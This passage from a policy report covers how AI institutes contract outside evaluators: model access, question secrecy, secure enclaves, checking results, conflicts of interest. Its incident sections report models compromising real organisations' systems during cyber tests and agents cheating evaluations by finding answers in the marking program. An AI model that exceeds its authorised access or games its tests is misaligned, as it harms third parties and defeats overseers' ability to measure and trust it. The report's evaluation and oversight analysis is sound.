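The AI Office should ask the developer for access first and use Article 92 if the developer refuses, delays or offers a version too restricted to test properly. Even when the developer is cooperating, the contractor should prepare for a dispute from the start by recording which version of the model it tested, which tools it used and how it marked the answers. Without those records, the Commission may have to repeat the test before it can rely on the result.

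## Setting terms for model access, secrecy, security and test quality

A contractor can use an unreleased model only as the developer allows, unless the European Commission has appointed the contractor. An institute that depends on the developer's consent must therefore agree on terms with both the developer and the contractor before a test starts. If the two sets of terms do not match, the institute may pay for a test that the contractor has no right to run.

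### Whether access passes to the contractor

The US institute's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the tests would take place in classified environments. NIST wrote only that the agreements support testing in such environments, so some of it may be unclassified.

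NIST's announcement does not mention contractors, and its phrase "evaluators from across government" most naturally means employees of other agencies. But companies and universities run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories under contract, and ten of those laboratories belong to the institute's TRAINS Taskforce. A laboratory scientist who tests a model may therefore be a contractor's employee.

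The wording of the agreements determines whether a firm such as Deloitte could see the same model, but the announcement does not reproduce it. NIST described the agreements as flexible enough to allow quick responses to advances in AI, so they may let the institute bring in outside testers later.

The institute can negotiate a general clause with the developer that lets it use any contractor bound by the same duties as its own staff. This is the quickest option when a model arrives at short notice, but the developer may not accept an unnamed firm that could also be working for a competitor. The developer is more likely to accept a clause that lets it approve each firm, but it could then veto a tester with a reputation for finding faults.

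The institute can also have a few named contractor staff work in its offices, on its machines. The developer then has no extra premises to worry about, and the institute can watch the work. A contractor that only builds tests doesn't need model access. If a contractor does need it, the institute should get the developer's approval when signing or renewing the access agreement, because there may be only days left once a model is ready for testing.

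A contractor that runs a test needs as much access as the institute's own testers would. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the institute's renaming, sets out what that means:

- a version of the model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, alongside the version meant for release;
- the ability to switch the other safeguards on and off;
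- the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular task;
- regular technical discussions with the developer's staff before and during the test.

A contractor that misses those discussions may set the model up badly and underestimate it.

The developer may also restrict what a tester can investigate. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let METR's researchers investigate. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The institute should list such exclusions for contractors before they bid.

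### Who owns the tests

The institute can buy a test outright, or the contractor can keep it and license its use. If the institute owns the test, it can change the questions, give them to another contractor or share them with a partner abroad. Ownership also stops the contractor from selling the same test to a developer, which could then train its model on the questions. But a contractor will charge more for work it cannot reuse, and a firm that has spent years building a bank of questions may not sell it at all.

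The institute should at least own whatever it needs to run and check the test without the contractor: the questions, answers, marking schemes and human testers' results. The contractor can keep the general software and methods it brought to the job, as long as the institute has a permanent licence to use them. The contract should also require the contractor to deliver complete working files, because ownership is of little use if the only copy is on the contractor's servers.

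Contractors should label their existing material before handing it over. In its 2026 notice about hosting models, NIST warned firms that it would assume unlimited rights to any technical data in their replies that they did not mark as proprietary. The warning covered only those replies, but it is a reason not to leave ownership to a default rule.

### Keeping the questions secret

Questions can reach a developer through the contractor, or through the developer's own servers when someone puts them to its model.

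For the second route, the usual protection is a no-logging promise like the one the UK institute asks for. Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google DeepMind write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has kept such a promise.

The institute has more control over the contractor. It can demand exclusive use of the questions and forbid staff to enter them into any model that keeps logs, as the British specification for Hack The Box did. It can also order more questions than it needs and choose the final set, so that even the people who wrote them do not know which ones will count. The spares can replace any that leak. MLCommons, which runs the safety benchmark AILuminate, keeps reserve sets of prompts for this purpose.

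Secret questions are harder for outsiders to correct. The institute can reduce this problem by publishing its method with a few sample questions, and by asking an independent expert to review the rest in confidence.

### Publishing the results

The contractor usually wants to publish, because published work brings in business. A ban on publishing would also discourage academics, who need publications for their careers. The developer may want to keep a bad result private, and the institute may want to withhold details that could help someone cause harm.

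If only the institute can publish, the work may never appear. AP reported that the American institute has stopped publishing, though the institute's web page still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026 (NIST). The developer of an open-weight model has no contractual say in whether such results appear.

A reasonable compromise is to let the contractor publish its methods after the institute has checked them for dangerous details, and its scores after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, in which the developer can correct errors and fix weaknesses. If the institute does not object by the deadline, the contractor can publish. This works for an unreleased model only if the access agreement contains the same terms, because otherwise the developer could block publication that the institute had promised to allow.

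### Vetting staff and deleting data

Contractors' staff need security clearances for classified tests. For other work, the institute can require either full clearance or a lighter check of identity, employment history and outside interests. Full clearance is safer but slow, and it may exclude the foreign specialists whom the British institute has been willing to hire. It is probably necessary for someone who attacks an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, but probably not for a chemist who writes questions from published textbooks.

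The UK institute restricts access even among its own employees. It groups them by role, keeps a list of names for each group, and lets people see only what they need. It uses one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-deployment test, so a misdirected email should reveal less. A contractor can adopt the same system. The institute should approve each person on the contractor's lists, including subcontractors' staff, before work begins, and the contractor should remove people as soon as they leave the project.

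A firm that only supplies computers has no need to keep the prompts and answers, but one that runs tests should not destroy its records immediately, because a fault may emerge months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January 2026. The contractor should therefore give the institute the complete record, then delete its own copies and confirm the deletion in writing. Because the developer should keep no record of the questions, the institute's copy has to be complete and secure.

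### Testing without revealing the model or the questions

Technical controls could eventually replace some of these promises. The US institute's research agreement with OpenMined covers evaluations in which the model or the benchmark must stay secret, as well as the data. NIST gave measuring AI's effect on workers' productivity as one possible use, so the work extends beyond dangerous capabilities.

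OpenMined's main product is PySyft, a free software library. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) explains that PySyft can combine several privacy techniques. The important one here is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The enclave also produces a signed record of the software it is running, so both sides can check that nobody has changed that software.

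Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a trial in 2024 by OpenMined and staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. It went as follows:

1. Each side made a fake version of its secret material, with the same format as the real one.
2. A researcher used the fakes to write the evaluation program.
3. Both sides read the program, checked the enclave's signed record and gave their approval.
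4. The real model and questions travelled to the enclave in encrypted form. The program ran, the agreed person received the results, and the enclave shut down.

The "real" material was also a stand-in, made up of the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and the participants spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run.

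OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the method first protected real secrets in August 2026. AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused AILuminate prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. These pilots were separate from OpenMined's agreement with the US institute. "Frontier-class" is a generous description, since Google had presented Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family.

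Secret code was also a problem in the 2026 pilots. The developer's program for running the model and the evaluator's marking program could both contain trade secrets, but neither side wanted to approve a program it couldn't read. According to MINT Research, each side was allowed to hide parts of its code, provided those parts used only operations from an approved list, none of which can send anything over the network. An evaluator can then accept hidden code knowing it cannot send the test questions out.

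The pilots did not fully achieve this. Some of Google's code went unchecked, which AVERI accepted, and Google's own services helped to produce the proof that the enclave was genuine. A government testing for national security risks would probably want someone other than the developer to provide that proof. The test also ran on a single graphics processor, whereas large frontier models need many working together. The estimated extra computing cost was under 5 per cent, and legal agreements and code review were again the larger expense.

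An enclave would solve much of the access problem for a contractor that has written a question benchmark, because the firm could test an unreleased model without holding a copy. It is less suited to agent tasks, in which the model needs tools and a network of machines to work on. The institute would still have to decide who reads the model's answers, since these could themselves be dangerous.

### Hosting open-weight models

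To test open-weight models, an institute needs computers powerful enough to run them. Commercial services can provide these, but a service could keep the institute's questions, filter the model's answers or run the model badly. NIST turned such concerns into requirements in a notice in early 2026.

Firms had to explain how they could make a new model available within a few business days of its release and handle surges in use. They also needed a checklist to confirm that each model was running correctly, since a faulty setup would lower its score.

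NIST wanted unfiltered access to the model, without the hidden formatting that usually separates a user's words from the model's. It also wanted direct use of the graphics processors so it could run its own programs instead of only sending prompts. The host would not be allowed to keep any prompts or answers, and would have to store and process all data in the United States and follow NIST's security standard for sensitive government information. These terms would let the institute study a Chinese model without sending any prompts to China.

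Replies were originally due by 10 March, as Hansen reported for MeriTalk. NIST later revised the notice and extended the deadline to 16 March. It expected to invite quotations by the end of March and award a contract by the end of June. Any contract would appear in a separate award notice.

### Checking the contractor's work

An institute should not pay the full price for a test until its own staff have tried it. First, a specialist who did not write the questions should answer them without seeing the answer key. If the specialist disagrees with the key, the question may be ambiguous or wrong. Open-ended questions also need marking schemes that list the essential parts of a correct answer and any acceptable alternatives.

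Another AI model often marks the tested model's answers. The UK institute calibrates these automatic markers against scores from human experts. A contractor should do the same and hand over both sets of scores for each question, because a marker that is too generous on some questions and too harsh on others can still produce the right average.

Scores also need a baseline. The AI Security Institute compares models with people or with other leading models, and warns that the details of the human test matter. Experts given ten minutes and no internet may look worse than a model for reasons unrelated to skill. The contract should specify the participants' expertise, time limit, internet access and any incentive to do well.

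Repeat runs are necessary because a model can fail a task once and succeed the next time. If a model can break into a test server on 20 per cent of attempts, a single run has an 80 per cent chance of missing that ability. With ten independent runs, the chance falls to about 11 per cent.

Repeated runs also help the institute check a contractor's figures. If the contractor reports 12 successes in 20 runs and the institute gets 9 in 20, chance could easily explain the difference. If they get 120 and 90 successes in 200 runs each, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and someone should find out whether the two used different tools, settings or versions of the model.

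The institute also needs to read transcripts, the records of what the model did at each step, because a model may have reached a correct answer by cheating. In a hacking task to find a hidden file, for example, an agent might find the answer in the marking program without breaking into anything. The score would then overstate its hacking ability, although the shortcut might be worrying in itself. MINT Research reported that OpenAI found rising rates of complex cheating during one training run, and the American institute has published a research post on cheating in agent evaluations.

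Testers will also overestimate a model if they score it on the same questions they used while trying different prompts and tools to draw out its full ability. The UK institute keeps separate questions for each purpose. A contractor should deliver two sets of questions and keep them apart.

Much of this checking can happen before the model arrives. The UK institute plans its experiments in advance and has the plans reviewed, along with a draft report and the kinds of claims it expects to make. An institute could require a contractor to submit the same documents for approval before it grants access. This would leave less to do under pressure and make it harder to change the method after seeing an inconvenient result.

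The terms should also allow enough time for evaluation. The UK institute estimated that even a light, automated round of tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report, although the tests themselves take only a few days. More thorough rounds can take several weeks.

### Tests that reached real companies

It became clear in 2026 that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had got into the systems of real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests by one company, Irregular. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* confirms that Irregular's founders started it in 2023 as Pattern Labs, so it is the same company that wrote cyber tests for the UK institute. The tests that went wrong were for AI developers, not governments.

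Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic told the models in these capture-the-flag tasks that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. OpenAI's account, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted, adds that a fictional target in one test had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

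Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. Google disclosed one in September, seven weeks after Anthropic, although Irregular had told the developers involved in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Anthropic had meanwhile found a fourth incident. To look for others, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but it found no further cases of similar severity (Anthropic).

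Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosed cases to one problem in a single test scenario. The company had checked the fictional name but missed the real site, which was not widely known. It wrote that models strayed in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also wrote that the real site's security was so weak that most frontier models could have broken in. Irregular disabled the test, made sure the affected parties knew, and promised more manual review and a team to challenge its safety assumptions.

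Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. The company typically had 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Lahav called the fix straightforward and said the company had made it the same day. He presumably meant the day someone noticed the problem, since the earliest known incident dates from January.

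Irregular has been less open about how many incidents there were. In August, a spokesperson declined to say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case was not yet public at that point. Security experts later criticised the company's report for omitting the total, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to work with Irregular despite this, and Anthropic also brought METR into the review.

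Constantin argues that the cases reveal more about how a supplier was managed than about models escaping control. That is mostly right, since the environment was already open and the models didn't need to break out. But the developers share some responsibility. Anthropic acknowledged that both sides could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, and that its models might have acted differently if the prompt had told them they had internet access (Defense One (2026)).

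Moving the work in-house would not remove the risk, since government testers have also had a serious incident. In August 2026, Martin wrote, the UK institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted against real software developers during one of the institute's evaluations. The institute had allowed the model to use the internet, so the incident did not result from a failure to block access.

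### Contract terms that follow from the incidents

An institute that hires a firm to run cyber tests can deal with most of these failures in the contract.

| What went wrong | Term to include |
|---|---|
| The developer and the tester had different ideas of the setup | All parties sign one description of it, covering internet access and what the model will be told |
| The internet connection was open | The contractor blocks all connections except those on an approved list, and tests the block before each run |
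| A fictional name matched a real website | The contractor rechecks every name before each run, or uses web addresses reserved for testing |
| The tester was short of time | The institute sets a minimum period for setup checks, and the contractor may postpone a run without penalty |
| Nobody noticed models leaving the test environment | Software watches network traffic and stops the run if a model contacts an unapproved address |
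| One incident went undetected for months | The institute keeps full transcripts and network logs for at least a year |
| The number of incidents remained unclear | The contractor reports every incident in which the same environment was involved, including those affecting other clients, without naming them |
| Disclosure took weeks | The contractor notifies the institute within 24 hours, and the contract settles who informs the victims and the public |

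Reading a sample of transcripts can't replace the monitoring. If a model strays in one run out of 10,000, someone who reads 500 transcripts has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a case, and would have to read about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Ordinary security software doesn't help much either because, as Irregular points out, it flags the attacks that the models are supposed to make. Any connection to an address outside the test is a simpler signal, and is suspicious however normal the attack looks.

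On 16 October 2026 NIST, the US National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. They include using computing infrastructure only once, sending all permitted traffic through a monitored gateway, and assessing the risks before a test starts (National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). Testers should also confirm that they have contained an incident before agents resume work, and notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An institute can make these voluntary practices binding on a contractor by writing them into the contract.

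However, the institute should be careful about copying the guidance's definition of an incident, which covers significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent. A contractor could argue that a model that attacked the wrong company was following its instructions, because its task was to attack a company of that name. It would be safer to require a report whenever a model makes unauthorised contact with a real system, whatever its instructions.

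The contract can allow internet access for a particular test if the institute approves the reason in writing, lists the sites the model may use and has someone watching who can stop it. A complete ban would go too far. Lahav and the UK institute have both argued that controlled access may be the best way to test some hacking abilities, because real attackers use the internet too.

The contract also needs to settle who pays if a model damages someone else's system. Martin found that questions about legal liability remained unanswered after the Irregular incidents. A small firm may be unable to pay a large claim, and Irregular has only about 35 employees. The institute should therefore require insurance and check that it covers damage caused by a model under test. If no insurer will provide that cover at a reasonable price, the institute must either accept the risk itself or not run the test.

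## Finding and limiting conflicts of interest

Many organisations that can test frontier models also work for the companies that build them. This can create a conflict of interest, a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favour or harm a developer whose model it tests. Under the standard in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), "a neutral third party" should develop the tests. Few evaluators with the necessary skills are wholly neutral, so officials usually have to decide which ties should exclude a contractor and which only require precautions.

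### How a tie can change a result

An evaluator can favour a developer without falsifying anything, because testing involves many judgements. It can choose questions that suit the developer, mark answers generously, or put the worst finding on the last page of its report. If a model completes a dangerous task only occasionally, the evaluator can also make just a few attempts, then truthfully report that the model failed every time.

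The most common conflict of interest is probably that an evaluator also has AI developers as customers. It may fear losing a contract if it writes a harsh report, especially if one developer provides much of its income. An evaluator with five developers as customers has less reason to favour any one of them, but it may still avoid findings that would hurt all five, such as evidence that a safeguard they all use does not work.

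Ownership is a stronger tie, because an owner shares in the evaluator's profits and may influence who runs it. Meta, for example, owns a stake in Scale AI. Grants from a developers' association are a weaker tie, since no single company controls the money, but they can still affect what an evaluator studies. If the association pays for research on biological weapons and not on how developers treat whistleblowers, evaluators will tend to study biological weapons.

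A consultancy that installs a developer's models for other businesses can have a conflict of interest even if the developer pays it nothing, because a report that the model is unsafe could put off the consultancy's own clients. An institute that asks only whether a firm receives money from developers would miss this conflict.

It would also miss conflicts that come from hoping for future work. An evaluator that has no developers as customers may want one next year, so it could play down a danger to please developers. An institute that pays for research into dangerous capabilities may order more if the contractor finds some, so the contractor could also exaggerate a danger to please the institute.

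A former employee of a developer may still own its shares or hope to return. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British Taskforce, had been an early investor in Anthropic and acted to avoid a conflict of interest, according to The New York Times. In the United States, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns reportedly had to leave the top job at the US institute after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), though his past employer alone does not explain why.

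An evaluator can also profit from a test it wrote for a government. If an institute adopts the test, developers will want to know how their models would do on it, and the evaluator can charge them for running it. The evaluator then has a reason to recommend its own test over a better one and to keep quiet about its faults. Running the test for developers can also spoil it by exposing its questions.

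### Looking for evidence of bias

A contractor's tie to a developer is a reason to check its results, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. There appears to be no public evidence that such a tie has changed the outcome of a government evaluation. This is only mildly reassuring, because the institutes publish few results on particular models and outsiders can rarely tell which contractor worked on them.

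Research on credit ratings suggests how an institute could look for bias. In 1970, the rating agency Moody's stopped charging investors for its ratings and began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's was charging the companies, and the gap disappeared once both did.

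An institute could check a contractor for favouritism by having its own staff mark the same answers. Suppose the test measures dangerous knowledge, so a low score is good for the developer. A contractor that gives every model 8 points less than the staff do is a lenient marker, but one that gives its customers' models 8 points less and other models only 1 point less may be favouring its customers. The institute would need results for a fair number of models before it could rule out chance.

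Having staff re-mark the contractor's results only detects bias in marking. If the contractor chose easy questions or made too few attempts, the staff would be marking the same weak evidence and would agree with the contractor's marks. To check for these problems, the institute would have to rerun some of the tests itself.

### Faculty, OpenAI and the British institute

Faculty, a London AI company, was working with OpenAI before it had a contract to test models for the British government. In March 2023 OpenAI asked it to help businesses adopt ChatGPT and other products. Faculty (2023) announced that it was OpenAI's first partner for technical integration and its only partner in Europe. Its role was to "evaluate, optimise and integrate" OpenAI's products, so its commercial work included assessing them as well as installing them.

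Faculty's relationship with OpenAI was public. ADS, the British defence industry's trade association, calls the company OpenAI's "only Technical Partner" in its profile *Faculty Science Ltd*. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) and Large Language Model (LLM) Operational Integration*, a listing on the government's online marketplace, Faculty offers to help public bodies connect language models to their existing software, and gives ChatGPT plugins as an example.

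On 5 September 2023, two days before the Taskforce published its call for neutral testers, the science department (DSIT) concluded a £487,325 contract with Faculty for AI safety research. The contract was one of DSIT's first direct awards. DSIT referred to a "unique capability" but did not describe it.

A larger contract followed in January 2024, worth £1,054,475 for three months. According to Contracts Finder (2024), this was another direct award, and the entry gives no reason for the lack of competition. The work covered models that handle several kinds of data, a system for producing jailbreaks, ways of obscuring biological data, and spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim).

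Faculty's contract to map the weak points of closed-source AI systems from November 2024 was the most awkward in terms of conflicts of interest. DSIT wanted a "significant strategic collaborator" whose findings would directly inform the institute's assessment of how secure such systems were. The systems were not named. If they included ChatGPT, Faculty was looking for faults in a product it helped businesses to adopt, and if they included a competitor's model, it was collecting information that could have been useful to its partner, OpenAI.

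The contract documents show little about how the government handled conflicts of interest. The AI Safety Institute's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) lists "None" under special terms, so any rule on conflicts had to come from the standard terms, the specification or Faculty's bid. The form also lists two important subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, whose ties a thorough check would have covered.

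#### Defence work

Public criticism of Faculty focused on its military work. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* reported that the company was developing AI for military drones while holding at least £26.6 million in government contracts. Its partner Hadean, a British start-up, said they were working on identifying subjects, tracking movement and "exploring autonomous swarming".

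In *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* (Coulter, 2025), Faculty's head of defence, Andrew van der Lem, responded to a Guardian story that had quoted concerns about the company's military work and its ties to government. He said many people had "treated it as an advert". He also said that employees could opt out of defence projects and that Faculty worked only with countries allied to Britain.

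These answers deal with the ethics of military work, not whether Faculty could judge a model fairly. The defence business, which had about 70 employees by March 2025, led to a relationship that gave Faculty a reason to favour a particular developer, though building software for drones does not in itself create one. Faculty and the French developer Mistral had agreed to introduce each other to potential clients, and van der Lem told Coulter that language models like Mistral's were an important part of what a military could use. Faculty would have found it harder to make that case after publishing evidence that such models were easy to manipulate.

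#### The new owner

Accenture, the global consulting company, completed its purchase of Faculty on 16 March 2026. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, also became Accenture's chief technology officer and joined its management committee, according to Accenture (2026).

The purchase increased the conflict of interest. According to OpenAI, Accenture builds OpenAI's technology into its consulting work and gives ChatGPT to tens of thousands of its own staff. In February 2026 Accenture also became one of four consultancies that help businesses adopt Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Accenture and Capgemini do the detailed work of connecting Frontier to clients' systems. Warner therefore runs an evaluator while setting technology strategy for a company that earns money from deploying OpenAI's products.

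When Accenture announced in January that it was buying Faculty, it wrote that Faculty worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to make their models safe, and with the UK institute on basic safety assessments of general-purpose models. The Stack (2026) listed OpenAI as one of Faculty's customers, along with the National Health Service and the Ministry of Defence.

This means that the institute should not rely on Faculty alone to judge an OpenAI model, and that the institute's checks from 2023 are out of date, though it doesn't show that Faculty was lenient with OpenAI. A contractor's ties can change completely when someone buys it, so a contract should require the contractor to report a change of ownership and allow the institute to withdraw.

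### SecureBio's work for developers and governments

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that does work for both the US institute and the EU AI Office, has a wider range of ties than Faculty and has been unusually open about them. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), written by two of its leaders, describes licensing tests to several frontier developers and presents this as a more durable source of income than one-off projects. SecureBio also assessed models before release, checked the quality of developers' tests and supplied human experts' scores for comparison.

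Some of SecureBio's work went into the models themselves. It gave developers training data and lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to filter the text that several frontier models were trained on. It also helped study jailbreaks and how to prevent them.

This creates a problem that asking about customers would not reveal. If the filtering works, the models should know less about dangerous biology and score lower on SecureBio's own tests. A low score would then help the developer and promote SecureBio's filtering. An evaluator in that position might choose questions on the topics it had told the developer to remove, and miss dangerous knowledge elsewhere. The simplest precaution is to have someone else write the questions for any model that SecureBio helped to filter.

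SecureBio also has an incentive in the opposite direction, to find that models are dangerous, because it depends on governments, developers and donors taking biological risk seriously. The two incentives may partly cancel out, but an institute cannot know by how much, so it would do better to check SecureBio's work.

#### Grants from the developers' association

SecureBio also received several grants in 2025 from what Mueller and Donoughe call the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the Frontier Model Forum. The grants funded research on AI agents and operational security, among other work. The forum is a developer-supported nonprofit whose board consists of executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Annual Report*.

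The forum channels much of its support for outside research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool set up in late 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund helped pay for SecureBio's 322-question Virology Capabilities Test.

A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first, which kept it at arm's length from developers. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum took over. In November the forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $473,000. That average is larger than SecureBio's only known order from NIST, though the size of SecureBio's own grants is not public. Grants from an association run by developers may therefore matter as much to an evaluator's budget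 as a government contract.

The same fund also gave a grant to Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor on the EU's contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Nemesys used the grant to build about 1,000 prompts on dangerous bacteria. At least two of the six organisations on that contract have therefore received money from a fund that developers helped to finance. This is probably hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, but the AI Office should know about it before it asks either organisation to judge the other's test.

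SecureBio has some income that does not come from developers or governments, including a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Mueller and Donoughe leave out the amounts and the names of the developers that hold licences. An official needs both, because a developer that provides 2 per cent of a contractor's income is much less of a worry than one that provides 40 per cent.

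### Evaluators that refuse payment

METR's stated policy has been not to accept payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, so a developer cannot threaten to withhold a fee. It has accepted free access to models and credits for using them.

An evaluator that refuses payment from developers still depends on them for access to their models. If its reputation rests on testing unreleased systems, it needs developers to keep inviting it, and free credits can be worth a lot when a test takes thousands of runs. Refusing payment also makes the evaluator depend on donors, who may have strong views about AI.

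The same questions apply to Apollo Research, which now works inside OpenAI's laboratories. Before giving Apollo a government contract, an official should ask who pays for that work, whether the fee depends on how often OpenAI requests tests, and whether Apollo could publish a result OpenAI disliked. If OpenAI pays a fixed sum in advance, Apollo has less to lose from an unfavorable report than if it has to win each job separately.

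### What US purchasing rules cover

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchases, requires officials to look for organisational conflicts of interest before they award a contract. For many years these rules were in Subpart 9.5. A January 2025 proposal would have moved them to Part 3, and the government began a wider rewrite of the regulation that spring, so the subpart number may have changed.

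Lawyers usually divide the conflicts into three types.

**Unequal access to information** arises when a contractor learns something confidential through one government job that helps it win another. A firm that helped NIST plan its testing budget, for example, would have an unfair advantage in bidding for the tests. The ordinary experience a contractor gains from doing the work does not usually count as an unfair advantage.

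**Biased ground rules** arise when a contractor helps write the requirements for work it could then win. SecureBio briefed the US institute's staff working on biology standards, according to Mueller and Donoughe. A supplier would have this type of conflict if it went further than a briefing and drafted a standard that only its own test could meet.

**Impaired objectivity** is the type of conflict that best fits evaluators' ties to AI developers. It arises when a contractor's judgement for the government could affect its business interests. The traditional rule warned against having a contractor evaluate its own products or a competitor's without safeguards. An evaluator that judges a customer's model is in a similar position if it could lose the customer over a bad result.

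The rules apply to nonprofits as well as companies. An official who finds a significant conflict must avoid or reduce it, but the agency can waive the rules in writing if that is in the government's interest. A waiver might be reasonable when only one organisation can do an urgent test, provided someone else checks the result.

### What British purchasing rules cover

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since 24 February 2025, covers conflicts of interest in sections 81 to 83. A buyer must take all reasonable steps to identify conflicts, and must write a conflicts assessment before it advertises a contract. The assessment must also address circumstances that could make a reasonable person wrongly believe there was a conflict. If a conflict would give a supplier an unfair advantage and nothing else can prevent this, the buyer must exclude the supplier.

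These duties mainly cover people who influence the buyer's decisions, such as a DSIT official who owns shares in a bidder. They fit less well when a contractor wins fairly and then tests a model made by another of its customers, because that conflict harms the quality of the evidence, not the other bidders. The Act also covers how a contract is managed after the award, so it may reach a contractor whose advice influences the institute's later decisions. Writing a contract clause about ties to developers would be safer than relying on that.

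Many of the institute's contracts probably fall under older, narrower rules. DSIT makes most of its call-offs from an AI services list that predates the Act, and purchases from such lists generally stay under the 2015 regulations, which focus on conflicts among the buyer's own staff. The 2023 contract with Faculty is harder to classify because DSIT selected the option for procurements outside the regulations in its notice, but cited an exception in those same regulations to justify the lack of competition.

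### Agreements that are not purchases

Scale AI and OpenMined have CRADAs, a kind of research agreement, with the US institute. Under US law, a CRADA is not a procurement contract, so the federal purchasing rules on conflicts of interest do not apply to it. NIST has its own conflict rule for these agreements, but that rule does not cover the partner's ties.

The rules also do not cover the memoranda of understanding on model access that NIST signed with Anthropic and OpenAI. They are less necessary there, because a developer's interest in its own model is obvious. The larger gap concerns authorised testers. A firm that NIST endorses to test models and judge the results may not have to satisfy the conflict rules, because the government does not pay it, even though the rules apply to a firm that NIST pays $300,000 to write questions.

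British grants and unpaid partnerships raise a similar problem because the Procurement Act covers contracts for goods, services and works. An institute in either country can close the gap without a new law by putting the same conflict-of-interest terms into every agreement, paid or unpaid.

### Which remedies work

#### Disclosure

Disclosure takes little effort, and an institute cannot manage a conflict it does not know about. But disclosure does not make the evaluator fairer. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this gave even higher figures than those who did not, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough.

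A government institute is better placed than those participants because it can demand the records, rerun the test or hire someone else. Disclosure is useful if it leads the institute to do one of these things. If the institute only files the disclosure form, it may trust the contractor more than it should.

#### Recusal and separate teams

Recusal means that someone with a conflict takes no part in a decision. It suits individuals. For example, a scientist who owns shares in Google can work on Anthropic's model instead. Recusal rarely suits a whole company, because everyone there depends on the same income.

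Many companies offer to assign the conflicted work to a separate team with its own files and computers. Like Scale's promises after Meta's investment, this protects against leaks more than bias, because both teams report to the same managers, who still want to keep the customer. The Government Accountability Office, which rules on disputes about US federal contracts, has long distinguished between these two risks. A firm like Faculty might therefore convince an official that it can keep information secret and still be the wrong choice to judge OpenAI's model.

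#### Rotation

US law requires the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to change after five years, and the EU generally requires the company to change its audit firm after ten. The idea is that a newcomer is less attached to the client and may notice mistakes the previous auditor accepted, but newcomers also know less about the company. Research on whether changing the whole firm improves audits has produced mixed results.

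Rotating contractors would be difficult in AI testing, where there may be only three or four suitable firms for a subject and most have the same customers. It would be better to have a second firm repeat a small part of each job, perhaps a tenth of the tasks. The institute could then compare the two firms' results on every job, and would have a second supplier that knew the work.

#### Pooled funding

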